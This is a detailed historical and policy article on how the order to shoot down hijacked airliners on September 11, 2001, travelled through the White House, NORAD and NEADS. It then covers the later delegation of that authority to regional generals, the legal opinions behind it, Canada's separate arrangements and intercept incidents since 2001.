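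Rumsfeld and Cheney handled another decision that morning more formally. At 10:43 the NMCC announced that Rumsfeld was raising the military's alert level to DEFCON 3. Cheney asked him to check with Bush first, and at 10:45 the NMCC told everybody to hold off. A minute later it reinstated the order. According to the notes to the 9/11 Commission's report, Rumsfeld had concluded from the Pentagon's directives that he could give the order himself. He told Bush about it at 11:15.

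The change put NORAD's transition rules into effect. According to the 9/11 Commission staff's preliminary memorandum, General Eberhart then had clear shoot-down authority regardless of what Bush had said to Cheney. But by 10:46, 43 minutes had passed since the last hijacked airliner crashed.

### The helicopter

At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard of another hijacked aircraft, this time only five to ten miles away. Thinking they had a minute or two, Cheney again gave authority to "take out" the aircraft. At 10:33 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, relayed this message for General Myers over the conference call. According to the NMCC's log, Hadley added that any information the military could gather before it had to fire would be useful.

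Nobody in the shelter could tell what happened next. One witness said that such an aircraft drops below the radar and then is "just continually hovering in your imagination". Those in the shelter eventually learned that it had been a medical evacuation helicopter.

*9-11*, on the website oredigger61, quotes the journalist Barton Gellman's biography of Cheney, in which the FAA's projection put United 93 80 miles out, then 60, then 10. The helicopter fits the time of the 10:30 alarm better than the last of these reports does, because an aircraft 80 miles away at 10:12 and flying at 500 miles an hour, the speed Gellman gives, would have arrived by about 10:22.

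The helicopter's crew were in little danger, because the fighters then over the city had no permission to shoot and the first jet from Andrews did not take off until 10:38. A faster chain of command would have delivered this mistaken order to a pilot as quickly as a correct one. The pilot would probably have recognized the helicopter on sight, but only with good visibility and enough time to look.

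The Department of Defense's *Air Threat Conference and DDO Conference*, a declassified transcript of the Pentagon's call, shows the same difficulty later in the day. NORAD was following two low, slow aircraft near Washington that it suspected were helicopters. After about an hour, it had lost both from radar without identifying them. Bush faced a similar problem when he reached a base in Nebraska that afternoon. Officers asked him to authorize shooting down a flight from Madrid, and he told them to follow their rules of engagement. A few minutes later, they told him it had landed in Madrid.

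### From Washington to NEADS

The order reached the Pentagon quickly. The NMCC's log records it at 10:12, and between 10:14 and 10:19 a lieutenant colonel at the White House repeatedly told the NMCC that Cheney had cleared fighters to engage. General Eberhart told the Commission that the order had already gone down NORAD's chain of command by the time he arrived at Cheyenne Mountain.

Messages on the Continental Region's chat system show that the shoot-down order had not gone far. At 10:11 the Western sector asked which rules of engagement (ROE) applied. At 10:14 the region told the Western and Southeast sectors to arm their fighters with live missiles, but at 10:16 a region officer wrote that peacetime rules were still in force. The Western sector asked about the rules again at 10:24. Two minutes later the same officer replied that they were "still peacetime ROE" and that the National Command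 Authority was working on changes. By then Cheney had given the order twice and Bush had confirmed it.

At 10:31, nineteen minutes after the NMCC's first entry, General Arnold had his staff announce on the chat system that the vice president had cleared them "to intercept tracks of interest and shoot them down if they do not respond". The Commission could not establish how the order traveled through NORAD, so it is impossible to tell who delayed it or whether anyone did so deliberately. An officer could reasonably have wanted to confirm an order to kill a planeload of passengers, especially when it came from the vice president.

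The conditions for firing also changed as the order moved.

| Time | Where | When fighters could fire |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | NEADS, to the Langley pilots | Never: "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:12 | NMCC log | Once they had confirmed that the aircraft was a hijack |
| 10:16 | NMCC log | At any aircraft inbound to Washington "without authorization" |
| 10:31 | Continental Region chat | At "tracks of interest" that did not respond |
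| 10:42 | Continental Region chat | At aircraft that did not respond, in order to save lives on the ground |

The 10:16 entry could mean either that the pilots needed no further permission or that they could fire at any aircraft that had no permission to be there. Arnold's message left out the requirement to confirm a hijacking and did not define a response, even though an airliner with a broken radio would not respond either.

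The officers at NEADS first learned of the order from this message. On the tapes, one of them reads it aloud, and the controllers answer that the director of operations "is saying no". Colonel Marr told the Commission that he did not pass the order on because he was unaware of its ramifications. The mission commander and the senior weapons director said they were unsure how the pilots would, or should, carry it out. According to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*, military officials also explained that the pilots did not yet have specific targets, and that nobody could simply tell them to shoot down any commercial plane.

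These explanations are good reasons to ask a question about a superior's order, but weaker reasons for doing nothing with it. The officers seem to have been troubled by what the order meant in practice. They did not mention Cheney's doubtful place in the chain of command in their explanations.

The logs and the Commission's final times agree on the main events. The NMCC logged Cheney's authorizations at 10:12 and 10:16, both within the Commission's ranges. Hadley's message about the helicopter is at 10:30 in the log and 10:33 in the report, and the conversation between Cheney and Rumsfeld is at 10:34 and 10:35 in the log and 10:39 in the report. The Commission allowed an error of three minutes either way for its conference call times. That margin covers the difference for Hadley's message but not the difference of four or five minutes for the conversation with Rumsfeld.

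A stranger entry in the NORAD command director's log records Cheney directing that fighters may engage any threatening aircraft over Washington. The entry has no time, but its place in the log would put it between 9:25 and 9:33, when Cheney was still in his office. The staff marked it as an anomaly. None of these differences changes when NEADS received the order.

The conference transcript gives almost no times, and the passages in which Cheney's orders should appear are blacked out, so it cannot settle the remaining doubts. But it shows how little the people on the call knew about their own fighters. At about 10:07 an Air Force officer asked what fighter coverage Washington had, and NORAD could not say. After the FAA joined at 10:17, Myers asked who was controlling the aircraft over the city. The FAA answered that, as far as it knew, its Washington center was. The deputy director for operations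 then asked the Air Force and NORAD who had tactical control of the fighters, and the only reply that is not blacked out is a request to stand by. After the move to DEFCON 3, he was still asking NORAD which rules of engagement applied to an unidentified aircraft off Massachusetts.

### The Langley and Andrews pilots

The F-16s from Langley were circling Washington by then. NEADS had told their pilots to "ID type and tail", which meant to report each aircraft's type and tail registration. The pilots knew they had to turn aircraft away from the city, but nobody had told them why they had taken off, so they didn't know that the threat came from hijacked airliners. The lead pilot told the Commission that when he saw the Pentagon burning, he "reverted to the Russian threat" and thought a cruise missile had come in from the sea.

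The other fighters came from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland and belonged to the 113th Wing of the District of Columbia Air National Guard. A member of the Guard there recalled on Bunk that its chain of command did not run through NORAD. It had no rules of engagement for such a mission, and he had never thought about what one over American soil might be like.

General David Wherley, the wing's commander, had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted fighters, so he called to ask. The agent he reached was on another phone with an agent at the White House, who said he was getting his instructions from Cheney. Wherley was to send up fighters to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. He translated this into a term his pilots knew, "weapons free", which left the decision to fire with the lead pilot. He gave this order to the pilots who took off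 at 10:42 and afterward.

The Langley pilots were armed but had no permission to shoot. The first pilots with permission, Lieutenant Colonel Marc Sasseville and Lieutenant Heather Penney, took off at 10:42 with no missiles and only training ammunition for their guns. They have since said that they were prepared to ram an airliner.

Wherley's pilots got their instructions about half an hour after Cheney's first authorization, so the irregular route was not especially fast. But Wherley turned a vague instruction into a recognized rule of engagement, which nobody did for the Langley pilots. He also gave wide discretion to pilots who had never trained for the situation, relying on an agent who was relaying what another agent had said.

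Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about the Andrews fighters. According to Zelikow, Bush was surprised and asked the chairman to repeat the words "ordered by the Secret Service". Their account is hard to reconcile with the White House agent's statement that the instructions came from Cheney, unless the agent was relaying Cheney's general orders without telling him which fighters would carry them out.

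The Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the NMCC knew that morning that the Andrews jets were airborne under different rules. The transcript of the conference call partly conflicts with this finding. Some time after the declaration of DEFCON 3, NORAD reported that two F-16s were scrambling from Andrews and that the base was preparing four more. NORAD therefore knew about some of the Andrews fighters, though perhaps not the first ones. The readable parts of the transcript do not show that anybody on the call knew the Andrews pilots were flying weapons free.

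Early accounts of the day repeated Cheney's mistaken belief that NORAD's pilots had permission to fire. The Commission's tapes and interviews have superseded those accounts.

### Whether the military could have stopped United 93

NORAD officials consistently said that they would have stopped United 93 if its passengers had not fought back. The 9/11 Commission staff replied, "We are not so sure." NORAD's claim relied on the false timeline that its officials had given in 2003.

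The Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and probably before 10:23. NEADS heard about the hijacking at 10:07, so NORAD would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to find the aircraft, get permission to shoot it down and pass the order to the pilots. Within that time, the pilots would also have had to authenticate the order, intercept the aircraft and fire. The order reached NEADS 8 to 18 minutes after United 93 would have arrived. At about 10:07, somebody on the conference call put the flying time to Washington at 25 minutes. Even by that estimate, the aircraft would have arrived at about the time NEADS read the message.

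There were four separate delays, and they partly overlapped because the White House heard about United 93 before NEADS did.

| Delay | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9:34, FAA headquarters learned of the hijacking | 10:07, NEADS learned of it | 33 minutes |
| Decision | 10:02, the shelter heard of an inbound aircraft | About 10:12, Cheney authorized fire | About 10 minutes |
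| Transmission | About 10:12 | 10:31, NEADS read the order | About 19 minutes |
| Understanding | 10:31 | NEADS never passed the order on | No end |

A quicker decision would have made little difference on its own. If Cheney had given the order at 10:02 and it had taken as long to reach NEADS, NEADS would have read it at 10:21, eight minutes after the plane's earliest likely arrival and two minutes before the latest.

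Sending the order to the pilots instantly would have helped more, but only if United 93 had arrived late. If the pilots had received the order at 10:12, they would have had one minute before a 10:13 arrival or eleven minutes before a 10:23 arrival. They would still have needed NEADS to find the aircraft.

Earlier detection would have helped most. If FAA headquarters had called NEADS at 9:34, and the decision and transmission had still taken as long as they did, the order would have reached NEADS at about 10:03, 10 to 20 minutes before United 93 could have arrived. NEADS could also have started tracking the aircraft before its transponder signal disappeared at 9:41. This calculation is optimistic because the leaders would have been hard to reach. Bush was about to leave for the airport, Secret Service agents were about to move Cheney, and Rumsfeld would soon be in the parking lot.

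Even then, someone at NEADS would have had to pass the order on. The officers might have found this easier with a known hijacked airliner on their screens, since they would no longer have been telling pilots to fire on unspecified traffic. But they would have needed to know what counted as a failure to respond, and the pilots would have needed to know that they were looking for an airliner. Stopping United 93 would therefore have required better detection and understanding, and also better transmission of the order if the aircraft had arrived early.

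The best argument for NORAD's claim is that a commander might have ordered a shoot-down without waiting for Washington. NORAD's rules may have allowed this, and by 10:07 the country was clearly under attack. The Commission thought such an order possible but unlikely, given the gravity of shooting down an airliner and NORAD's caution about making a mistake. At 10:10, half an hour after an airliner had hit the Pentagon, NEADS was still telling the Langley pilots that they could not shoot, which supports the Commission's view.

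## Authority passes to regional commanders

Within days of the attacks, President Bush approved rules of engagement that allowed two Air Force generals to order a hijacked airliner shot down without asking him first. General Eberhart disclosed the arrangement in an interview that The New York Times printed on September 27 as *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets* (2001). General Arnold held the authority for the contiguous United States, and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz for Alaska. Hawaii came under the Pacific Command instead of NORAD.

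The two generals could use this power only when an attack was seconds away and they had no time to reach Eberhart or the president. "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the president," Eberhart said.

### The duty to consult

Secretary Rumsfeld described the rules to reporters the same day, in a Pentagon briefing transcribed in CNN's *America's New War* (2001). He and General Hugh Shelton, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had drafted the rules, and Bush had accepted them. If time permitted, a general with delegated authority had to take the case at once to the combatant commander, who for NORAD was Eberhart, and then to Rumsfeld. If there was still time, Rumsfeld would take it to the president.

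When Major Nasypany got no answer about Delta 1989 on September 11, his pilots had no permission to fire. Under the new rules, a regional general who could not get an answer in time could decide alone whether to shoot down an airliner.

It is less clear how much new power the rules created. CNN's *U.S. Military Authorized to Shoot Down Hijacked Commercial Planes* (2001) reported that only the president could authorize a shoot-down before the attacks, but NORAD's older rules may already have given some of that power to its commanders. Arnold evidently thought he had it, since he told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that if United 93 had kept coming, he would have used "some emergency authorities" and ordered his pilots to fire, although he fully expected the president's approval to arrive. The delegation probably mattered most because an officer in Arnold's position no longer had to work out,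 with an airliner approaching, whether rules written for Soviet bombers applied to it.

CNN's correspondent gave two versions of when a commander could act alone. He first said a commander could decide if the president was out of reach or had no time to decide, then said this would happen only if the president was out of reach. The versions differ if the president is on the phone but still asking questions as the aircraft approaches. In both Eberhart's and Rumsfeld's accounts, the commander's authority depends on how much time is left, so the broader version is probably right.

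### Rumsfeld's argument and Shelton's worry

When reporters asked what would prevent a mistake, Rumsfeld replied in part that the people at risk on September 11 were those in the aircraft, so the authority did "not have to be delegated down very far" and could stay with very senior officers. Rules of engagement traditionally give troops a good deal of latitude because they may have to defend their own lives. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. But a fighter pilot flying beside a hijacked airliner is not under attack and does not need that latitude for self-defense.

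This is a good reason not to treat a shoot-down as self-defense, but it leaves out the people on the ground, who were also at risk. Troops have latitude partly because they are in danger and partly because they have no time to ask, and lack of time is as much a problem with an airliner near the White House as in an ambush. When a reporter asked Rumsfeld about a pilot who sees an airliner heading for the White House and cannot reach anybody, Rumsfeld would not say whether the pilot could fire.

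He said instead that the president, the secretary of defense and the combatant commanders were "never more than a minute or two away from a secure phone". Rumsfeld had been farther than that from one for part of the morning of September 11, and Bush's phone line had been unreliable. The claim is more believable for the next two weeks, when Rumsfeld took many calls about suspicious aircraft.

Shelton was more worried that pilots would wait too long. He said that none of them had "a loose trigger finger", that the last thing any of them wanted was to engage a commercial aircraft, and that they might not have time to be as sure as they would want. Eberhart later made a similar point about the pilots of September 11. He thought they would have been "trigger hesitant, not trigger happy", according to a 9/11 Commission staff member's notes of an interview with him (National Archives, *Kevin's NORAD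 HQ notes*, 2004).

Keeping the decision with a general only partly addresses Shelton's concern. The pilot no longer has to judge whether to fire but still has to fire. Officers on the ground can also hesitate, as they did at NEADS when they did not pass on Cheney's order.

### The case for secrecy

Rumsfeld refused to go into detail because, he said, the more precisely the public knew the rules, the more easily an attacker could exploit them. This is a persuasive reason to keep thresholds secret, such as how close an aircraft may come to a city before somebody has to decide, since a hijacker who knew the limit could stay just outside it until the last moment. It is a weaker reason to hide which officers hold the authority, and Eberhart had just given two of their names to a newspaper.

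The government has also not disclosed whether the rules require a general to wait while passengers try to overpower hijackers. When a reporter asked what assurance passengers had that a fighter would not shoot them down during such an attempt, Rumsfeld replied that nobody had shot at any aircraft so far and that the rules were under continuous review. Brigadier General Duane Deal, who commanded the Cheyenne Mountain Operations Center, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Noble Eagle Without End* (2005) that NORAD would be trying to give passengers every possible chance to take over.

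### From a radar track to an order

The new mission, Operation Noble Eagle, began on September 14, 2001. Its first task was to get warnings to NORAD more directly. Within two weeks NORAD had a direct telephone line to the FAA and an FAA liaison in its operations center. Eberhart told the 9/11 Commission that by June 2004 NORAD was listening on the same network as the FAA and receiving data from almost a hundred additional radars. It could also launch fighters before the FAA asked for them, by sending them on a "training sortie" toward the problem.

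Steven Armstrong, NORAD's chief of North American air defense operations, described the next steps in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Noble Eagle Flies On* (2013). Staff at the sector in Rome, New York, now called the Eastern Air Defense Sector, check a suspicious aircraft's heading, altitude and speed. If they cannot quickly resolve the matter by radio, pilots go to battle stations and may then scramble. Coast Guard helicopters handle many of the small, slow aircraft because an F-16 has trouble flying slowly enough to stay with them.

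NORAD can meanwhile call a "Noble Eagle" or "domestic event" conference, which Deal said in 2005 could include people "up to and including the Secretary of Defense". This makes the duty to consult practical to carry out, since the officers and officials who may have to decide are already listening to the same reports. On September 11, the FAA could not join the Pentagon's call until 10:17.

The interceptors then try to make the aircraft turn away by calling it on the radio, using hand signals, flying in front of it and firing warning flares. First Air Force's *NORAD Intercepts Aircraft Violating Temporary Flight Restrictions over Palm Beach, Florida* (2025) describes F-16s using a "headbutt maneuver", a close pass across the aircraft's nose, to get a private pilot's attention. Around Washington, ground stations can also flash red and green lasers at a pilot who has strayed into restricted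 airspace.

An option between warning an airliner and shooting it down would be very useful. Commissioner Lehman said at the 2004 hearing that Israel's air force carried missiles with inert warheads, designed to force an airliner to land without destroying it, and asked what the American military had. General Myers said he knew of at least one program, but that it was classified. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Years of Noble Eagle* (2007), NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian general Eric Findley, said that several technologies were under study. They would take a while to develop, and the companies that sell aircraft would have to cooperate.

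If the warnings fail, the decision belongs to what Armstrong called an "engagement authority" at a regional air defense center. The interceptor pilots are this officer's "eyes and ears" and may fire only on orders or in self-defense. Armstrong said that everyone in the chain trained regularly for this, and that the rules on who could order a shoot-down were no longer ambiguous.

Pilots may have had more freedom at first than under the rule Armstrong described in 2013. When the 113th Wing at Andrews received its official rules from NORAD, its officers were relieved to find them essentially the same as the Secret Service's instructions, which General Wherley had translated as "weapons free." The officers may have meant only that both sets of instructions covered the same kinds of aircraft. But Eberhart told the Commission's staff that after Cheney's order, pilots could have acted on their own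 if they saw hostile intent and had no time to ask.

### When to tell the pilot

At the 2004 hearing, Commissioner Timothy Roemer suggested that passing Cheney's order to the pilots early would have made a mistake less likely, because they would have had more time to absorb it. Eberhart disagreed, as he thought it was safer to put the order into terms the pilots knew before sending it.

Arnold defended Colonel Marr on similar grounds. In training, he said, controllers "pass along the authorities when they're required". They first send the fighter to intercept an aircraft and turn it away, and they tell the pilot "You're cleared to fire" only if that fails. Since the Langley fighters had no target, Arnold saw nothing wrong with holding the order back.

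This is a reasonable way to avoid shooting down the wrong aircraft, but the pilot must know what kind of mission it is, which the Langley pilots did not, and somebody must be ready to give the clearance within seconds. By 2007 it was "pretty clear" to Lieutenant Colonel Lance Etne of the 113th Wing how the authority would reach his cockpit, but he was less sure how many steps it had to pass through.

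### Rehearsing the decision

Eberhart told the Commission's staff that in some exercises before 2001, the decision to shoot down a commercial aircraft had gone up to the National Command Authority. But in those exercises the leaders always had plenty of time, and the aircraft was still transmitting its position.

About two years after the attacks, crews and commanders were practicing shoot-downs two to four times a week, according to a news summary on the website OODA Loop. They also practiced authenticating the order, so that nobody could get a pilot to fire by claiming over the radio to be the president.

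In the Falcon Virgo exercises around Washington, a light aircraft from the Civil Air Patrol, the Air Force's volunteer auxiliary, plays the intruder. The crews usually fly late at night, when the capital's airports are less busy. The sector, the Continental Region, NORAD headquarters, the FAA and the Coast Guard work through the whole sequence, from the first radar track to a judgment about the pilot's intent. Another series, Vigilant Eagle, covers the response to a hijacked airliner flying between Russia and North America. In August 2013, Canadian fighters intercepted an aircraft standing in for a hijacked Boeing 757 over Alaska and handed it to Russian fighters at the edge of American airspace.

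These exercises are a good test of telephones, radars and procedures, which failed badly on September 11, but they show much less about whether a general would give the order, or a pilot obey it, with real passengers on board. Lieutenant Colonel George Degnon, who commanded a fighter squadron at Andrews, said in 2007 that whoever fired the shot was "never going to be the same" but that he knew everyone was ready to do it. He knew his pilots, but neither he nor they had ever had to shoot down an airliner.

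### Eberhart's seventeen minutes

Eberhart told the 9/11 Commission in June 2004 that NORAD could now stop all four aircraft. For American 11, he said, it would have at least 17 minutes' warning, and its fighters would be in position to fire for eight of those minutes. He said the actual warning on September 11 was six minutes, although the Commission's staff counted nine. His estimate of what NORAD could now do came from its modeling and depends on several assumptions.

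Seventeen minutes before the impact was just before 8:30, less than five minutes after Boston controllers recognized the hijacking. NORAD would have to hear of it within those five minutes, but on September 11 it took about thirteen. Eberhart said he was assuming the FAA would report a hijacking as soon as it knew. He also expected airline crews to change their transponder code at the first sign of trouble.

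The fighters in the model have eight minutes in firing position, which leaves nine minutes to get there. On September 11, the Otis fighters took more than nine minutes just to get airborne after Boston's call, and they were then still far from New York. The modeled fighters must therefore have started much closer to New York or already been in the air, so most of the improvement comes from faster detection and better-placed aircraft.

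Delegation matters in the last eight minutes before impact. On September 11, Cheney's order took about 19 minutes to get from the White House shelter to NEADS, longer than the entire warning time in Eberhart's model. With a similar delay, the fighters in the model would have reached the airliner and then waited for permission until it hit the tower.

A commander may have even less than eight minutes to decide. Eberhart wanted to see a hostile act first, such as the aircraft putting its nose down. He said an airliner flying level at 30,000 feet could still be part of an ordinary hijacking, or its passengers might regain control. A regional commander with delegated authority who waits for the dive has only the time between the dive and the impact to act, but shooting earlier may kill passengers who would have survived.

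Eberhart admitted that no arrangement could stop somebody who took off from a small airport and crashed five or ten minutes later. Washington has a similar problem, because its restricted zone reaches only about 34 miles from the center, which an airliner flying at 500 miles an hour would cross in about four minutes. Lieutenant Colonel David Miles, who ran the alert force at Andrews, said in 2007 that the decision there would have to come in "minutes, if not seconds".

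### The legal basis at home

When the rules took effect, the government had published no legal opinion on destroying a civil aircraft over American territory to stop an attack. The 9/11 Commission's staff later looked for a statute but found none.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, made a longer argument on October 23, about a month after Eberhart's disclosure. In *Authority for Use of Military Force To Combat Terrorist Activities*, the office's John Yoo and Robert Delahunty (2001) advised the White House and the Pentagon that the president could use the armed forces against foreign terrorists inside the United States. One of their examples was destroying a hijacked civil aircraft when the circumstances indicated that the hijackers meant to crash it into a populated area.

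They based this mainly on Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president chief executive and commander in chief. In their view, those roles included the power to answer a direct attack with force, at home as well as abroad. They added that Congress had recognized this power in September 2001, when it authorized force in response to the attacks.

Yoo and Delahunty argued that the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce the law, did not cover military operations against terrorists. They also thought that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, would not apply, and that if it did, the need to prevent an attack would usually make the operation reasonable.

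Their view of how the Posse Comitatus Act applied to an attack was not unusual. Jamie Gorelick, a 9/11 Commission member and former general counsel of the Defense Department, said at the 2004 hearing that the act kept soldiers from arresting people but not from defending the country against an attack inside its borders. General Myers replied that there was "probably a plethora of opinions".

Seven years after the memorandum, the same office backed away from it. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *October 23, 2001 OLC Opinion Addressing the Domestic Use of Military Force* (2008), Steven Bradbury advised caution before relying on it "in any respect". He also listed five points that nobody should treat as authoritative:

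- The Fourth Amendment does not apply to domestic military operations against terrorists.
- Military necessity could override free speech and other individual rights.
- Deploying troops at home against terrorism is always a military act, so the Posse Comitatus Act never applies.
- Congress's authorization of force in 2001 created an exception to that act.
- The Insurrection Act gave the president a general power to use troops at home against future terrorism.

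A further memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel (2009) rejected claims in other opinions from the same period. When the Obama administration published the documents that March, UPI (2009) reported that the Bush administration had withdrawn them. That is slightly too strong for the October 2001 memorandum, because Bradbury rejected particular claims in it and left the rest in place with a warning.

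Bradbury's list did not include the argument from Article II, which a shoot-down order needs most. The president's power to give such an order therefore still has a respectable basis, though government lawyers can no longer safely cite the memorandum. That basis is strongest for the kind of attack that happened in 2001, because Yoo and Delahunty reached their conclusion about international or foreign terrorists. A general watching a radar screen may not be able to tell whether the person in the cockpit belongs to al-Qaeda or has a private grievance. Bradbury's five points also did not cover whether a government may kill passengers to save people on the ground.

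### Canada's separate decision

NORAD answers to two governments, and Canada did not give shoot-down authority to a regional general in September 2001. In *Responding To Crises*, Sullivan, a Canadian colonel, writes that the chief of the defence staff sent a message on September 19, 2001, confirming that only the Government of Canada could declare a civil aircraft hostile in Canadian airspace and order its engagement. Sullivan adds that whoever held this power would have to be instantly available day and night.

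That requirement worried people. OODA Loop's *Canadian air defence lags behind U.S. after Sept. 11* (2004) summarized a news report that tens of thousands of lives could depend on American fighters and "a desperate telephone call to an Ottawa cabinet minister". The report contrasted this with the instant authority of American commanders.

Canada later seems to have made some provision for the military to decide. *Classified documents reveal Canada's planned response to 9/11-style attack* (Everson, 2017), a CBC News report, describes a secret briefing that the government released with its deletions still readable. The briefing prepared General Jonathan Vance, the new chief of the defence staff in 2015, for the possibility that he would become the engagement authority. It drew on two secret cabinet orders, one of which dealt with an attack by a known terrorist group with which Canada was in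 armed conflict. The other covered help for the police in a more traditional hijacking, for example by a disgruntled person wanting to attack a company's headquarters. Canada has thus planned separately for the lone hijacker, whom the American memorandum's main conclusion did not cover.

A pilot from one country can fire under another country's authority. In February 2023 an American F-22 shot down an unidentified object over Yukon, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said he had ordered it, according to CTV News' *Norad shoots down 'unidentified object' over Yukon under PM Trudeau's orders*. The object was not an airliner, which made the order far easier to give.

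In parliamentary testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, the commander of the Royal Canadian Air Force said that shooting down an aircraft over Canada, even an American one, was a Canadian political decision. But he allowed for an exception, saying that the Americans would not decide alone "unless they thought that there was a threat to the United States". Much of Canada's population lives close to the border, where one airliner could threaten cities in both countries.

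### Who holds the authority now

Officials have described the American arrangement in different ways over the years.

| Year | Official | Who decides in American airspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Eberhart, NORAD's commander | The president if there is time, otherwise a regional general |
| 2005 | Deal, Cheyenne Mountain Operations Center | A "major national decision", with the secretary of defense able to join the call |
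| 2013 | Armstrong, NORAD | Engagement authorities at regional centers, no longer the highest levels of government |
| 2023 | Canada's chief of the defence staff | The president |

The Canadian statement, reproduced on openparliament.ca (2023), was that the engagement authority is the prime minister in Canada and the president in American airspace, "regardless of whose aircraft are there". This appears to contradict Armstrong, but the speaker was explaining which country decides and may not have meant to describe how the president delegates the power. In 2015, Canadian officials had also used "engagement authority" for a general who might have to act. Most likely, the president still holds the authority, and trained officers can exercise it when there is no time to ask.

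The rules may also have changed. Rumsfeld said in 2001 that authority went below the combatant commander "for periods of time", and a later president or secretary could have taken it back without telling the public.

Noble Eagle was still active in August 2026, when the Continental Region and First Air Force (CONR-1AF, 2026) reported that fighters and ground-based Avenger missile systems were guarding the airspace over Bedminster, New Jersey. In 2025 Lieutenant General Luke Ahmann commanded the region, as Arnold had in 2001. There appears to be no public statement from 2025 or 2026 that he or any other named officer may order an airliner shot down.

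The Pentagon has been more open about drones. A recent Department of War policy lets commanders use the "totality of circumstances" to judge whether a drone is a threat. The policy covers unmanned aircraft near protected sites and gives no one authority over airliners.

The current rules of engagement for airliners remain classified, so the public does not know what counts as a hostile act, how long a general must keep trying to reach a superior, or whether the rules make any exception for a pilot who loses contact. Canada's two cabinet orders were also secret. The briefing for Vance gave how long a decision would take, but Everson's report omits it because CBC chose to withhold many of the details for national security reasons.

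## Alarms since 2001 and the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft

NORAD's fighters have intercepted more than two thousand civil aircraft over North America since September 2001, and there is no public record of their firing on one with people aboard. Nearly all the pilots had lost their way, had equipment trouble or had not checked which airspace was closed. An officer with engagement authority therefore sees many false alarms and might at first mistake a real attack for another one.

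### How often fighters go up, and why

NORAD scrambled fighters about 125 times in 2000, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2005. In the first three years or so of Operation Noble Eagle, it scrambled fighters about 1,000 times and diverted others from patrols about 1,500 times. By 2013 Steven Armstrong of NORAD put the number of scrambles at about 135 a year and said it was falling. NORAD's current commander gave the Senate the newest figures in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force* (Guillot, 2026). He listed scrambles separately from "commits", in which fighters already on patrol go after an aircraft.

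| Period | Scrambles | Sent from patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 125 | None (no patrols) |
| September 2001 to early 2005 | About 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| 2013 | About 135 a year | Not given |
| 2025 | 77 | 136 |

The totals that officials have published are inconsistent. In 2007 Air & Space Forces Magazine counted just over 2,200 scrambles and diversions since the mission began, fewer than the 2,500 it had implied two years earlier. In 2013 it reported that the District of Columbia Air National Guard alone had scrambled more than 4,000 times. *Sky-high Safety Net* (2020), published in the US military magazine The Watch, gave more than 2,000 intercepts of nonmilitary aircraft since 2001. Some of these figures are probably counts of individual jets and others counts of events, so the trend is only approximate.

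Most of the early alarms came from pilots who strayed off course, switched off their transponders or signaled a hijacking by accident. The FAA took action against about 600 pilots from the start of 2003 to June 2005 for entering the capital's restricted zone. Washington averaged almost two events a day in 2013, nearly all involving small private planes. NORAD (2026) reported on June 11, 2026, that there had been more than a dozen intrusions around New York and New Jersey since the start of the month.

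Armstrong told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2013 that there had been no real "kamikaze" attack in the mission's first twelve years. That is true of airliners, but in January 2002 a fifteen-year-old flew a small plane into a Tampa office tower, killing himself. In 2010 a man with a grievance against the IRS flew another into its offices in Austin, killing himself and one employee. NORAD's fighters did not stop either plane, though both were too small to do damage on the scale of September 11.

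### An unidentified plane near the Capitol

On June 9, 2004, Kentucky governor Ernie Fletcher was flying to Washington for Ronald Reagan's funeral in a plane without a working transponder. FAA controllers knew whose plane it was. According to CBS News' *DC False Alarm Worries Officials*, they first thought that only its altitude signal had failed. When they found that the whole transponder had failed, they entered the plane's identity into their radar system by hand, ignoring the rule that should have kept it out.

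The center that coordinated security for the capital used a different radar system, so its staff saw an unidentified aircraft coming toward them. Police evacuated the Capitol. An official told the Washington Post that General Eberhart was on the telephone and "in position to make the call", according to Dawn's *Governor's plane caused scare at Reagan's funeral*.

The decision was whether to fire at a plane that nobody on the call could identify, although other officials could have told them what it was. The Post reported that Eberhart gave no order because clouds kept a fighter pilot from seeing the plane. Officials told CBS News that the rules of engagement had also kept patrolling jets from getting close enough to shoot. If both accounts are right, Eberhart's pilots could not have carried out the order he was preparing for.

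NORAD said the safe landing showed that its procedures worked. They worked in that nobody fired before identifying the target, but an attacker in the same plane would have had a good chance of reaching the Capitol. The FAA and the coordination center soon began using the same radar picture, which fixed the immediate cause of the alarm.

### A Cessna that would not turn back

Eleven months later, two men in a Cessna 150, one of them a student pilot, got lost on a flight from Pennsylvania. Cirillo (2005), an FAA vice president, gave senators a timeline in *The May 11 Incident That Led to the Evacuation*. At 11:28 the plane entered the restricted zone about 44 miles from Reagan National Airport, with no flight plan or radio contact. It then turned south toward the center of Washington. A customs helicopter reached it about ten miles north of the Capitol, but the two men did not respond to its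 signals. At noon the Defense Department authorized F-16s to drop warning flares.

The F-16 pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Tim Lehman, made three passes with flares and was prepared to shoot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot involved in DC intercept confident in security network*. The Cessna turned west about three miles from the White House. Because it flew at only about 100 miles an hour, officials had half an hour to respond, far more than NEADS had for any hijacked aircraft on September 11.

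Accounts differ on how close they came to firing. HeraldNet's *Rumsfeld OK'd shooting errant plane, officials say* (2005) cited two anonymous officials, one of whom said the plane was "15 to 20 seconds" from being shot down. Secretary Rumsfeld called the story untrue and said he "never even got on the phone". According to Dawn, a Pentagon spokesman said Rumsfeld had been available but the situation never reached the point where he had to decide.

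The denials seem more credible, partly because HeraldNet also reported that the military never judged the plane hostile. But it is still unclear how close the pilot was to receiving an order, since a general with delegated authority might not have needed Rumsfeld's approval.

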